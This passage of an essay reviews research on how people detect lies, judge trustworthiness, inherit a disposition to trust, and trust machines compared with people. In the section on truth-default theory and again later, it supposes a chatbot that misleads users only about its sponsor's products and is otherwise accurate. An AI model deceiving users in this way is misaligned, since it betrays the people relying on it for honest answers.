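Levine also thinks people score slightly above 50% because a few people are very bad liars and give themselves away, while most liars look no different from honest speakers. The averages are consistent with this. Suppose 13% of lies are obvious and judges disbelieve the rest as often as they disbelieve truths, 39% of the time. They would then catch 47% of all lies, which is what Bond and DePaulo found. Other mixtures would give the same total, so the match doesn't prove his explanation. If Levine is right, however, an average of 54% overstates how well people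 can recognise a competent liar.

In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with Chris Street's adaptive lie detector account, in which people reason roughly as Bayes' rule recommends. They use informative cues when they have them and otherwise rely on what they know of the situation, such as how often people lie in it. Both accounts treat truth bias as sensible in a mostly honest world, but Street's implies that people should become much more suspicious when they know that lies are common. His account makes it hard to explain why the judges made so few accusations after learning that half the statements were lies, unless they didn't want to cost the writers money.

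Neither account implies that it is sensible to believe a machine by default. Believing people by default works because many separate speakers have their own reasons to be honest, and Levine finds that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. A single chatbot answers all its users. If it misled them only about its sponsor's products, its correct answers on everything else would give them no reason to suspect it.

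Asking questions does not always help either. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which people find a speaker more believable after hearing someone question that speaker, even though they become no better at telling lies from truths. Questions help when they draw out facts that the listener can compare with other evidence. Levine and his colleagues object that most experiments make the judge a passive observer, whereas a real interrogator can ask strategic questions (reported in Jarrett, 2014, *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*). The 54% figure therefore measures how well people judge what they happen to see and hear, and a skilled questioner might do better.

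### Predicting whether a stranger will cooperate

Lie detection is only part of judging trustworthiness. A person may tell no lies and still keep money that a partner hoped to share. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people could predict such behaviour. Strangers talked in small groups and then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with one another. In this game each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The players also predicted one another's choices, and their predictions were more accurate than chance.

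The result supports Frank's view that people can recognise cooperators, but it does not show how. The players may have responded to emotional signals, or to what the others said about themselves. They may also have been better at judging how the conversation went than at judging the other person. If two people got on well, both might have cooperated and expected the other to do so, although either might have cheated someone they liked less.

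Frank also worked on a 2012 study, led by the psychologist David DeSteno, that tried to isolate the role of non-verbal behaviour. In its first experiment, 86 students formed 43 pairs of strangers. Some pairs talked face to face for five minutes, while the others used a text chat without emoticons. Each student then received four tokens, each worth $1 if kept and $2 if given to the partner. If both students gave away all their tokens, each got $8. A student who kept all four and received the partner's four got $12, and the partner got nothing.

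Students who had met face to face predicted their partner's gift with an average error about 37% smaller than those who had used text chat, although the two groups were equally generous. The evidence for this difference is thin, because a gap at least this large would appear in about one experiment in 20 even if meeting face to face made no difference (p = .05). Speaking is also faster than typing, so the students who met in person probably exchanged more words as well as more gestures.

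DeSteno and his colleagues then looked for the gestures that had helped. Coders counted 12 kinds of behaviour in the recordings, including smiles, nods and glances away. Taken together, touching the hands, touching the face, crossing the arms and leaning away went with smaller gifts, but none of the four predicted generosity by itself. The researchers chose these four partly by looking at which behaviours went with selfish choices in the same recordings. There are 495 ways to pick four behaviours out of 12, so some sets would probably appear to predict generosity by chance. The researchers described this part of their work as exploratory. Their second experiment used a robot to test how people react to the gestures, so it could not show whether the gestures reveal selfishness in humans.

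The students could not discuss the game or plan for it because they did not yet know its rules. This prevented deliberate deception, so the experiment may have measured how well people recognise selfishness that nobody is trying to hide. Bacharach and Gambetta's account of mimicry suggests that a swindler who knows which gestures cause distrust can avoid them.

### Judging faces

People often agree about which faces look trustworthy in photographs, but their impressions may be wrong. In 2013 Jean-François Bonnefon, Astrid Hopfensitz and Wim De Neys reported on trust games in which players saw only a photograph of a partner whose choice the researchers already knew. Players did somewhat better than chance when the researchers cropped the photographs to remove hair and clothing. The researchers suggested that people detect trustworthiness intuitively, and that explicit judgements and extra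 detail interfere with this.

In 2022, Bastian Jaeger and colleagues tested whether people can judge trustworthiness from photographs and found no such ability. In one study, participants decided whether to trust the people in the photographs, and in another they predicted how trustworthy those people would be. They could earn money by being right. Neither their decisions nor their predictions were related to how the people in the photographs had behaved, and cropping the photographs made no difference.

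Jaeger and colleagues looked for accuracy under the conditions that were supposed to produce it, so their result is strong evidence against the earlier claim. Even if Bonnefon and colleagues were right, the advantage would be small and would disappear when people saw hair and clothes, as they normally do. Airbnb guests who were influenced by hosts' photographs were therefore probably relying on a poor cue when they had a better one, the host's reputation score.

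### The cheater-detection debate

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that people evolved a specialised ability to detect cheaters, whom they define as people who take a benefit without meeting the condition attached to it. Much of their evidence comes from a reasoning puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s.

In one version of the puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants say which cards they must turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4.

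People do far better when the rule concerns a social exchange. Suppose a swimming pool has the rule "If you take a towel, you must pay a deposit". Each card shows whether a swimmer took a towel on one side and whether they paid on the other. The visible sides read "took a towel", "took no towel", "paid" and "did not pay". Most people see that they should check the swimmer who took a towel and the one who did not pay.

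Cosmides also reversed the order of such rules. If the pool's rule is "If you pay a deposit, you take a towel", the logical choice is to check anyone who paid and anyone who took no towel. In experiments she reported in 1989, people given reversed rules still tended to check anyone who had taken the benefit and anyone who had not paid. They seemed to be looking for cheats rather than for breaches of the rule as stated.

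Critics proposed more general explanations. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already argued in 1985 that people learn general schemas for reasoning about permission and obligation. People also do well on safety rules, such as wearing gloves to handle a chemical, where nobody gains by cheating. Cosmides and Tooby reply that people have a separate ability for reasoning about hazards. In support, they and their colleagues described a patient with brain damage who did much worse on exchange rules than on safety rules. In 2010 they and Clark Barrett reported that people did worse on exchange rules when a violation would be accidental or would bring no benefit, which a general schema for permission does not obviously predict.

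In 1995, Dan Sperber (who also helped develop the theory of epistemic vigilance), Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto made a different objection. They argued that the puzzle mostly measures how people understand the rule. Participants choose whichever cards the wording and the story make seem relevant, and a story about cheating draws attention to the person who took something without giving anything in return. By changing the wording and the story, they produced high success rates on rules that had nothing to do with exchange. Sperber and Girotto later concluded that the puzzle is a poor test of a cheater-detection ability, whether or not people have one.

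Even if Cosmides and Tooby are right, their evidence concerns a different skill from recognising an untrustworthy person. The cards accurately show who took a towel and who paid, and participants only have to decide which cards to check. They never have to judge a swimmer's honesty from the swimmer's manner. The skill of choosing what to check should carry over to machines. Someone who suspects a chatbot of favouring a sponsor can work out which answers to compare, but usually has no record of them.

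### How people uncover lies

Most lies also seem to come to light through records and other people. In 2002 Park, Levine and three colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out. According to Bond and DePaulo's summary, people rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. The discovery usually took days, weeks or even months, and it involved physical evidence or information from third parties. Levine adds confessions to the list.

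Such memories are an imperfect sample, because people can only recall lies they eventually uncovered. A liar's manner might have made them uneasy on many other occasions when no evidence turned up. People may also forget a vague suspicion once they have found solid evidence. Even so, the pattern fits the laboratory results. Nuria Sanchez points out that people outside the laboratory have time to look for evidence and can learn what the liar stood to gain, whereas in most experiments they have little besides behaviour to judge.

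In 2018 Novotny, Carr and colleagues, in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, objected that discovering a lie is a process that may begin with suspicion long before anyone finds proof. University at Buffalo's *Study* (2018) describes two experiments in which they asked some people how they had "discovered" a lie and others how they had "suspected" one. The first group mostly mentioned hard evidence, as in the 2002 study, but the second mentioned non-verbal behaviour most often. *How People Really Suspect Lies*, a re-examination of the same data, reports instead that other information still tended to matter more than behaviour, although behaviour played a larger part in arousing suspicion than in confirming it.

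Judging machines therefore differs less from judging people than Kubsch suggests when it comes to reading a speaker's manner, since people do that badly even with one another. The difference may be larger when it comes to discovering a falsehood afterwards. A friend who lies about where they spent the weekend risks a chance remark from someone who was there. A wrong answer about two medicines may never come to light, whether it comes from a chatbot or a pharmacist, but the pharmacist has colleagues who might notice the mistake, while often nobody else sees a conversation with a chatbot.

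A person's manner could still be useful as a reason to check what they say. A friend's awkwardness proves nothing, but it may lead someone to ask around. A chatbot that sounds equally calm whether it is right or wrong gives no such cue, so its user needs another reason to check, such as knowing that a drug company pays for the service.

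## Twin, genetic and survey studies of the disposition to trust

Bond and DePaulo found that people differ in how readily they believe others. Psychologists use the term "disposition to trust" for a person's general readiness to trust before knowing anything about the particular person or machine. If this disposition carries over from people to machines, some users will trust a new chatbot too much and others too little before asking it anything.

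Saying that people inherit this disposition could mean that all humans share a tendency to trust because it helped their ancestors, as in the simulations by Wilson and colleagues, or that some people trust more than others partly because their genes differ. The number of fingers on a person's hands is inherited in the first sense but mostly not in the second. Human genes produce ten fingers in nearly everyone, and most adults with fewer have lost some in accidents. Heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that goes with genetic differences, is therefore low for the number of fingers.

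Twin studies measure heritability, which concerns only differences between people. They can indicate how far differences in readiness to trust are associated with genes, upbringing or a person's own experiences. They can't test the claim that human judgement of trustworthiness evolved around other people, because if evolution had made everyone equally trusting, there would be no variation to explain.

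### How the twin method works

Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. If genes affect trust, identical twins should resemble each other in trust more than fraternal twins do.

Let h² be the heritability of trust and c² the share of variation that goes with surroundings the twins have in common, such as their parents and home. The correlation between identical twins, rMZ, should then equal h² + c², and the correlation between fraternal twins, rDZ, should equal half of h² plus c². Solving these two equations gives the formulas named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

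h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

The remainder, 1 − rMZ, covers experiences that the twins do not share, together with errors of measurement.

If the correlation is .30 for identical twins and .15 for fraternal twins, heritability is .30 and the shared family effect is zero. If both correlations are .20, heritability is zero and the shared family effect is .20. The two sets of correlations are close, so small errors in measuring them can completely change the conclusion.

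The formulas assume that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect trust. If they were, correlations of .30 and .15 could arise without any genetic influence. The method also assumes that the effects of genes simply add up, and that parents do not resemble each other in how trusting they are. If trusting people tend to marry each other, fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formulas will underestimate heritability.

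### Conflicting estimates

Some researchers have measured how much money twins send in the trust game. David Cesarini and colleagues tested twins in Sweden and the United States in 2008, who could send at most about $7. Reimann, Schilke and Cook (2017), in *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not*, studied female twins, who could send at most $1. Kettlewell and Tymula (2024), in *Heritability across different domains of trust*, let Australian twins send up to 11 Australian dollars and also asked them how much they trusted people in general.

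Other studies have relied on questionnaires alone. *The Genetic Origins of the Relationship between Psychological Traits and Social Trust* (Oskarsson, Dawes and colleagues, 2012) used a survey of Swedish twins. *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014) drew on questionnaires from Dutch twins and their siblings, parents, spouses and children. *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents* (Wootton, Davis and colleagues, 2016) used British 16-year-olds' yes-or-no answers to whether people in general can be trusted.

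| Study | Participants | Measure of trust | Estimated heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesarini and colleagues | 682 pairs in Sweden and the US | Trust game | 20% in Sweden, 10% in the US |
| Reimann and colleagues | Female twins in the US | Trust game | 30% |
| Kettlewell and Tymula | 1,120 twins in Australia | Trust game | None detected |
| Kettlewell and Tymula | The same twins | One question, scored 0 to 10 | 27% |
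| Oskarsson and colleagues | Over 2,000 pairs in Sweden | Survey questions | 33% for men, 39% for women |
| Van Lange and colleagues | 1,012 twins and relatives in the Netherlands | Three strongly worded statements | 5%, not significant |
| Wootton and colleagues | 7,352 twins in England and Wales | One yes/no question | 57% |

The Australian results are the most useful for explaining the spread, because the same people gave different results on different measures. *The Heritability of Trust and Trustworthiness Depends on the Measure of Trust*, a working paper by Kettlewell and Tymula (2021), reported correlations on the survey question of .317 for identical twins and .041 for fraternal twins. In the trust game the correlations were .151 and .152, and Falconer's formulas then give no genetic effect and a family effect of 15%. Kettlewell and Tymula suggest that genes may affect how people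 think they would behave more than how they do behave. They also suggest it is possible that the game measures only willingness to trust strangers with money.

The simple formulas give a heritability of 55% and a family effect of minus 24% for Kettlewell and Tymula's survey result. A family effect cannot be negative, so either chance has distorted the correlations or some genes have effects that are not additive, such as a gene that acts only in combination with another. Identical twins share such combinations, but fraternal twins often do not. Kettlewell and Tymula fitted a statistical model that assumed additive effects and obtained a heritability of 29%. *Genetic factors unveiled as key players in shaping your trust levels* (Dolan, 2024) gives 27% for the published version.

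Wootton and colleagues instead assumed that shared upbringing has no effect, and their 57% consists of 35% for additive genetic effects and 22% for combinations of genes. An ordinary twin study has too little information to estimate all three at once. This kind of choice can change even the results of a single study. Wootton and colleagues quote 20% and 10% for Cesarini's two samples, whereas Kettlewell and Tymula quote 32% for one and 16% for the other, from models that leave out shared upbringing.

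The Dutch study included many kinds of relatives, which let Van Lange and colleagues separate the effect of the genes that parents pass on from that of the attitudes they pass on. They attributed 5% of the variation in trust to each, and the remaining 90% to measurement error and experiences that relatives do not share. They could drop either the genes or the parental attitudes from their model without making its fit significantly worse, but not both. According to Kettlewell and Tymula, they would have estimated heritability at 16% or 17% if they had compared only the twins. Some of the effect that other studies attribute to genes may therefore be the influence of parents.

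The wording of the questions may also affect the estimates. One of the Dutch statements was "I dare to put my fate in the hands of most other people". Wootton and colleagues suspect that a statement this strong measures something different from their own mild question, to which 83% of the teenagers answered yes. Unreliable questions also lower heritability estimates, because careless answers make twins look less alike. In 2010 Patrick Sturgis and colleagues estimated the heritability of what four questions about trust had in common, which removes much of this noise, and got 66%. Their estimates for the individual questions ranged from 21% to 48%.

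Chance alone could explain much of the disagreement between the trust-game estimates. The Australian estimate of zero has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, by a rough calculation from the number of pairs, and the 30% that Reimann and colleagues reported is about as uncertain. A true heritability of 15% would be compatible with both estimates and with Cesarini's results. The gap between 5% and 57% in the surveys is harder to attribute to chance because the British sample was so large.

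Kettlewell and Tymula also pooled the twin studies, and the University of Technology Sydney puts the resulting genetic share at about 33%. That average combines measures of what may be different things. In the Australian data, people's trust in politicians correlated only weakly with their general trust (.20) and almost not at all with the money they sent in the game (.04).

Researchers can also estimate heritability from DNA without comparing twins, by testing whether unrelated people who share more of the common genetic variants are also more alike in how much they trust. This avoids the assumption about twins' surroundings, but it needs very large samples. Wootton and colleagues used data on 1,656 teenagers and estimated that common variants account for 7% of the variation in trust. The standard error was 17 percentage points, so their data are compatible with anything from zero to about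 40%. The 21% in their abstract is the 7% expressed as a share of the 35% from their twin analysis.

Trust can change quickly even if it is moderately heritable. Kettlewell and Tymula put the heritability of trust in politicians at 37% in their working paper. They also cite polls in which the share of Americans who trusted the government in Washington fell from 77% in 1964 to 17% in 2019, far too fast for genes to be the cause. Heritability concerns why some people trust more than others at a given time, and events can still raise or lower everyone's trust together.

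Genes may influence trust through other traits, so its heritability doesn't imply that there are genes for trust as such. In the Swedish survey, trust shared about 30% of its genetic influence with extraversion, intelligence and a sense of personal control taken together. Outgoing people, for example, may be more trusting because they meet more strangers, and most of those encounters go well.

### Whether people inherit trust and learn distrust

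Reimann and colleagues drew a striking contrast. Besides deciding how much money to send, their twins decided how much to take from another player, which the researchers treated as a measure of distrust. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in what they sent, but not in what they took. University of Arizona's *While Trust is Inherited, Distrust is Not* (2017) gives the estimates:

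| | Genes | Shared upbringing | Other experiences and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (money sent) | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Distrust (money taken) | 0% | 19% | 81% |

People may be born trusting and have to learn suspicion. If so, someone who has never been deceived by a machine might not be suspicious of one.

The figures do not support such a strong conclusion. An ability to distrust could be innate and still show no heritability if everyone had it, as with having ten fingers. Other experiences and error together also account for most of the variation on both tasks, so people may learn trust as well as distrust.

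The contrast is uncertain even as a claim about differences between people. Kettlewell and Tymula list the sample as 324 identical and 210 fraternal pairs. With that many pairs, the 30-point gap between the two heritabilities would have a standard error of roughly 24 points if the estimates were independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The university describes the same numbers as individual twins, which would make the gap even less certain. Models that assume no family effect give more precise estimates of heritability, but whether there is such an effect is part of what twin studies are meant to find out.

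The first half of the contrast also did not appear in Australia, where upbringing rather than genes seemed to affect how much money people sent. Kettlewell and Tymula suggest that the $1 stake in the American study may have been too small for participants to take the choice seriously. The tasks could also be measuring something other than trust, since people may take money out of greed and send it out of generosity.

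Other evidence does link distrust to upbringing. *Childhood maltreatment is associated with distrust and negatively biased emotion processing* reports that people who had suffered more maltreatment as children showed more distrust in an experimental game. Their distrust also fell less after the first round, when all the players received positive feedback. These results fit the idea that people learn distrust from bad treatment. But parents who mistreat their children also pass on their genes, and people who are distrustful for other reasons may remember their childhoods differently.

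### Single genes and oxytocin

*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment linking the DBH gene to how people use machines. The gene affects the balance between two chemical messengers, dopamine and norepinephrine, in the front of the brain. From 795 people whose DNA they had tested, the researchers chose 50 with variants associated with low activity of the DBH enzyme and 50 with variants associated with high activity.

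The participants played a simulated military exercise in which they had ten seconds to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose an artillery unit to engage it. A computer recommended a choice, and participants could click a button to see the distances it was based on. The computer was right in 80% of the 200 rounds. The two groups did equally well when it was right. When it was wrong, those with low enzyme activity were faster and more accurate, and checked its recommendations more often. Overall, they were right 89.9% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the others. Since the groups' accuracy differed only in the 40 rounds when the computer was wrong, the gap in those rounds must have been about 11 or 12 percentage points.

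The result concerns automation bias and may have little to do with trust. Parasuraman and colleagues chose the gene because they had already linked it to working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. People with better working memory may find it easier to check a recommendation in ten seconds, even if they trust the computer just as much. The gene accounted for about 12% of the variation in accuracy under bad advice among people chosen for having one of two contrasting combinations of variants. It would account for less in an ordinary group, where many people have neither combination.

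More generally, most positive results from studies of single genes can be wrong if few of the variants tested affect the trait. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 genetic variants affect a trait, and researchers test each variant in a study that has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. They will find five of the real effects and about 50 false ones, so only about 9% of their discoveries will be real. Most accusations of lying are wrong for the same reason when lies are rare.

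Studies of trust between people have had inconsistent results for the oxytocin receptor gene. Nishina, Takagishi and colleagues (2015), in *Polymorphism of the Oxytocin Receptor Gene Modulates Behavioral and Attitudinal Trust*, linked a variant in this gene to trust among men but not women. Among men, it accounted for about 3% of the variation in trusting attitudes. Wootton and colleagues tested seven variants in the same gene, close to one that earlier work had linked to trust, and detected no connection between any of them and trust. They suggest that the earlier findings may have been false positives, though their own sample could also have missed small effects.

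Oxytocin is a hormone involved in social bonding. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that people who inhaled it sent more money in a trust game. Ewart de Visser and colleagues used it in 2017 to test whether people trust machines the way they trust one another. Participants took advice from a plain computer, an animated avatar or a human. Those who had inhaled the hormone trusted and followed the avatar more than those given a placebo, but oxytocin made little difference to how they treated the computer or the human.

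De Visser and his colleagues took this as a sign that a moderately human-like machine can engage the biology of social trust. But if oxytocin raises trust between people, it should have raised trust in the human adviser too. The original trust-game finding also failed to hold up in 2020, when Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and a pre-registered plan and found no overall effect of oxytocin on trust. Their result removes most of the reason to expect oxytocin to raise trust in an avatar, though it does not directly refute the avatar result.

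### From trust in people to trust in machines

None of these twin studies measured trust in machines, so their results matter for chatbots only to the extent that people who trust others also trust technology. Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024), in *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, tested this by asking 669 British adults matching questions about humans and automated systems. The two dispositions correlated at .45 after correction for measurement error.

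A correlation of that size allows for many exceptions. If both dispositions follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who trust humans more than average will also trust technology more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The link may also be weaker elsewhere, as Everett and colleagues cite lower correlations in Germany and Singapore.

The correlation gives some idea of how much the heritability of trust in people could matter for trust in machines. If trust in people is 30% heritable and influences trust in technology with a strength of .45, genes acting through trust in people would account for .45² × 30%, or about 6%, of the variation in trust in technology. Other genes might also matter, for instance by making some people more interested in gadgets. Asking twins directly about their trust in machines would capture both kinds of genetic influence.

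Scholz and colleagues think that trust in people is the more general trait and that experience with technology modifies it. Their data fit this account but can't establish which came first. Agreeable and outgoing people tended to trust both humans and machines more. People who scored high on honesty and humility tended to trust other people more, but not machines. Those who enjoyed technology were especially trusting of machines. The participants also watched videos of two robots. Their disposition to trust technology predicted how much they trusted the robots and whether they would want to use them better than their disposition to trust people did.

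Participants judged roughly a third of the questions about a machine's benevolence and integrity impossible to answer properly. When they answered these anyway, their answers followed much the same pattern as those to the other questions. People may therefore form a view of a machine's honesty even when, on reflection, they doubt that the idea makes sense. The questionnaire cannot show what evidence they base that view on.

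The same general disposition seems to appear when people have to choose between advisers. Pearson (2016) asked 126 people to pick the safest route for a military convoy when a human and an automated tool disagreed about it. Participants with a more trusting disposition trusted both sources more. However, participants trusted the tool less when their workload was heavier, and trusted the human more when the risk was greater.

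Apart from the disposition to trust, no personal characteristic seems to predict trust in every kind of machine. Everett and colleagues report that extraverted, open and agreeable people generally trust AI more, and that people who are anxious about close relationships trust it less. The effects of age and gender are inconsistent. For example, women trusted an autonomous security robot more than men did, but among older adults, men trusted robots designed to assist them more than women did.

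Trust in AI varies widely between countries. Everett and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 studies in which average trust ranged from 47 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia, on a scale from 0 to 100. Another survey found higher trust in emerging economies such as Nigeria, India and Egypt. People in some countries may trust AI more because they have more confidence in their government to regulate it. Some of the gap may also arise because respondents in some cultures choose high scores more readily, or because the samples are not comparable.

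If the differences in trust between countries are real, some populations are probably poorly calibrated, because a chatbot that is equally accurate in Spain and Malaysia cannot deserve much more trust in one country than in the other. Accuracy may differ between countries, since answers vary with language and the studies in the review covered many kinds of AI, but nothing suggests that it is higher where trust is higher.

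People trust AI more for some uses than for others. Everett and colleagues describe a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half said they were willing to trust AI overall. Respondents were more willing to trust it in healthcare than in human resources, and trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI, which produces text and images. That distinction may not help someone who asks a chatbot about two medicines, because the question is medical but the system is generative. A person who trusts healthcare AI may extend that trust to a general chatbot that nobody has tested for medical use.

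## Experiments that compare trust in people with trust in machines

People who trust others readily also tend to trust technology, but that correlation doesn't show how they judge either one. They might look for the same cues in a machine as in a person, or they might rely on their beliefs about machines. To find out, some researchers have given machines human features. Others have attributed the same behaviour to a person in one condition and to a machine in another.

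### A robot with suspicious gestures

In their first experiment, David DeSteno and his colleagues linked four gestures to selfishness in students: touching the hands, touching the face, crossing the arms and leaning away. In their second, 64 people each talked for ten minutes with Nexi, a humanoid robot with a moving face, head and arms. Nexi made each of the four gestures one to three times with 31 participants, and only ordinary conversational gestures with the other 33. The participants did not know that experimenters in another room were operating the robot. One experimenter spoke for Nexi without knowing which set of gestures the participant was seeing, and another controlled its arms and torso. Each participant then played the token game from the first experiment with Nexi as their partner.

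Participants who had seen the four gestures trusted Nexi less, by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. They did not like it any less, so the drop in trust was not simply dislike. Those who trusted Nexi less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer. The effect on gifts was small. By a rough calculation from the researchers' figures, the loss of trust lowered them by about a seventh of a token, out of a possible four.

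The gestures carried no information about the machine, because the experimenters decided at random who would see them and Nexi was no more selfish towards one group than the other. A participant who knew this would have ignored the gestures, even if they do reveal selfishness in people. The participants made the same mistake as the user in the Bayes' rule example, who reads a machine's manner as if it were a person's.

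The experiment did not include a human partner making the same gestures, so it cannot show whether people react as strongly to a robot as to a person. Nexi had a human voice and a body built to move like a person's. A text-only chatbot has fewer such cues, though its tone is one of them.

### Treating computers as people

Psychologists had seen people apply social habits to much less lifelike machines. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues asked people to work with a computer and then rate how well it had done. People gave kinder ratings when they answered on the same computer than on a different one, as if to spare its feelings. Nass called the general idea "computers are social actors". On this view, people respond to a computer's social cues out of habit, without believing that it has feelings.

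*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar findings. People apply gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices. They also approve more of robots that fit a stereotype of the job, such as an extroverted medical robot or an introverted security robot. In some economic games, they behave generously towards computers.

These habits may fade. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers and did not find the effect. She suggested that people treat a technology socially only while it is new to them. Chatbots are newer than desktop computers and hold conversations, so people may still treat them socially, but the results from the 1990s cannot show that they do.

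### A human face and a useful voice

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) tested their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM) in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. According to the model, people trust a machine when they can predict when it will fail. A human-like feature should therefore improve their use of the machine only if it helps them make that prediction. If people instead judge machines by human cues, a human-like appearance should make them trust a machine more.

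Ninety-eight students used a simulated submarine periscope to identify 96 ships and their headings, and the researchers analysed the results of 93 students. A system called SAM gave advice, which the students could accept or replace with their own answer. SAM's advice was correct for half the ships. It was always correct in clear conditions, correct half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. The researchers warned everyone that SAM performed poorly in low visibility, and participants learned after each ship whether their answer was correct.

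Some students saw SAM as a humanoid robot that other people had picked from ten as looking the most competent and trustworthy. The rest saw a camera lens. SAM spoke in a monotone, with random rising and falling inflections, or with inflections the researchers called meaningful. The meaningful voice fell when SAM was right and rose, as in a question, on whichever part of its advice was wrong.

To measure how well students used the advice, the researchers calculated a score called d′, which compares how often a student accepted correct advice with how often the student accepted wrong advice. A student who accepted both equally often would score zero. Accepting 85% of the correct advice and 15% of the wrong advice gives a score of about 2.1, while accepting 99% and 1% gives about 4.7. Carter and colleagues call what d′ measures trust calibration, but in the terms defined earlier it is discrimination.

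| Version of SAM | Trust on a questionnaire | Discrimination (d′) | Confidence in accepted advice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 4.93 | 3.06 | 5.36 |
| Camera lens | 4.93 | 2.87 | 5.17 |
| Monotone voice | 4.55 | 2.06 | 4.99 |
| Random inflections | 4.90 | 2.16 | 4.97 |
| Meaningful inflections | 5.39 | 4.54 | 5.79 |

The robot's appearance did not affect how much the students said they trusted SAM or how well they told its good advice from its bad. Meaningful inflections made them much better at telling the two apart, and they also improved between the first 16 ships and the last 16. Meaningful inflections raised trust on the questionnaire compared with a monotone, but there was negligible evidence that they raised it compared with random inflections, although that evidence is described as decisive in the paper's abstract.

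The test of appearance was weak. Students who saw the humanoid robot rated SAM no more human-like than students who saw the lens. In a follow-up, 17 people who saw both pictures did rate the robot as more human-like, so the original students may have lacked a point of comparison. They may also have hardly noticed the picture. Every version of SAM had a man's name and a recorded human voice, so no group used a machine without human features.

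The success of the meaningful voice depended on SAM's inflections always being correct. The researchers knew which answers were wrong, recorded the voice to match, and taught the students in that group what the inflections meant. Commercial language models come with no such explanation of how their wording relates to their accuracy, and Ulmer and colleagues found that relationship inconsistent.

Random inflections did no measurable harm, which seems to contradict the results with Nexi, but the two experiments differed in feedback. Students who heard random inflections learned after each ship whether they had been right to rely on SAM, so they could discover that its tone meant nothing. Nexi's partners got no such feedback. Each piece of advice with random inflections also contained one rising and one falling tone, which gave students no reason to doubt the advice about one ship more than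 another. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when a machine sounds sure of some wrong answers and nobody corrects the user.

Earlier research also found only small effects of appearance. Carter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies from 1996 to 2005. Adding a human-like face accounted for about 2% of the variation both in how much people said they trusted a system and in how they behaved towards it. Making the face more realistic slightly increased stated trust but did not affect behaviour. Later results are mixed. In one study, a photograph of a young female doctor increased young people's trust in a medical app but not older people's.

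### The same behaviour under two labels

Researchers can isolate people's beliefs about machines by keeping the behaviour the same and changing only who or what appears to be responsible for it. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) did this in seven experiments at the University of Waterloo and University College London, reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*.

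In most of the experiments, participants watched another person or a machine choose which of two speckled images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the chooser had seemed, from 0 to 100. The same procedure generated the person's choices and the machine's. Other experiments used questions about which of two countries had more people, or which emotion a face was showing.

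| Task | Description of the machine | Confidence attributed to the machine | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint patterns, human-like choices | Robot | 54 | 46 |
| Faint patterns, machine-like choices | Robot | 64 | 52 |
| Faint patterns, machine-like choices | Computer algorithm | 57 | 48 |
| Country populations | Computer algorithm | 63 | 59 |
| Emotions in faces | Computer algorithm | 70 | 70 |

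Participants rated the machine as more confident, trustworthy and competent than the person in every task except judging emotions. With the human-like choices, the gap narrowed as participants watched but did not disappear.

The participants also took a quick answer from the robot as a sign of confidence, as they would with a person. This makes sense for humans, who tend to hesitate when unsure, but the speed of a real machine may depend mainly on its hardware. In the experiment with human-like choices, participants gave speed slightly more weight when judging the robot than when judging the person.

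The label also affected whether people took advice. In another experiment, 52 participants made their own choice, saw what the adviser had chosen and could then change their minds. When the advice differed from their choice, their odds of switching were about four times as high if it came from an algorithm as if it came from a person. The two advisers were equally accurate, so participants relied too much on the algorithm, too little on the person, or both.

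Colombatto and Fleming argue that people attribute more confidence to machines than to other people because they expect machines to be more accurate. To test this, they showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both algorithms were then right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the one that had started out more accurate as more confident (59 against 55) and more trustworthy. Chatbot users could similarly judge a new model by their impression of the one it replaced. The four-point gap in confidence is smaller than the gaps between robots and people in the pattern task, so a brief record of accuracy may explain only part of why people attribute more confidence to machines.

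None of the seven experiments used a chatbot's answers. Participants saw choices without any explanation, so they had little to judge by except speed, the difficulty of the task and the label.

### Distrusted advice that still persuades

People are more sceptical of machines when the advice is moral. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that participants trusted AI advisers less than humans who gave the same advice. They also trusted either kind of adviser less when it recommended harming some people for the greater good, and they expected AI to favour such choices. In University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*, participants who agreed with an AI's decision still expected to disagree with it in future.

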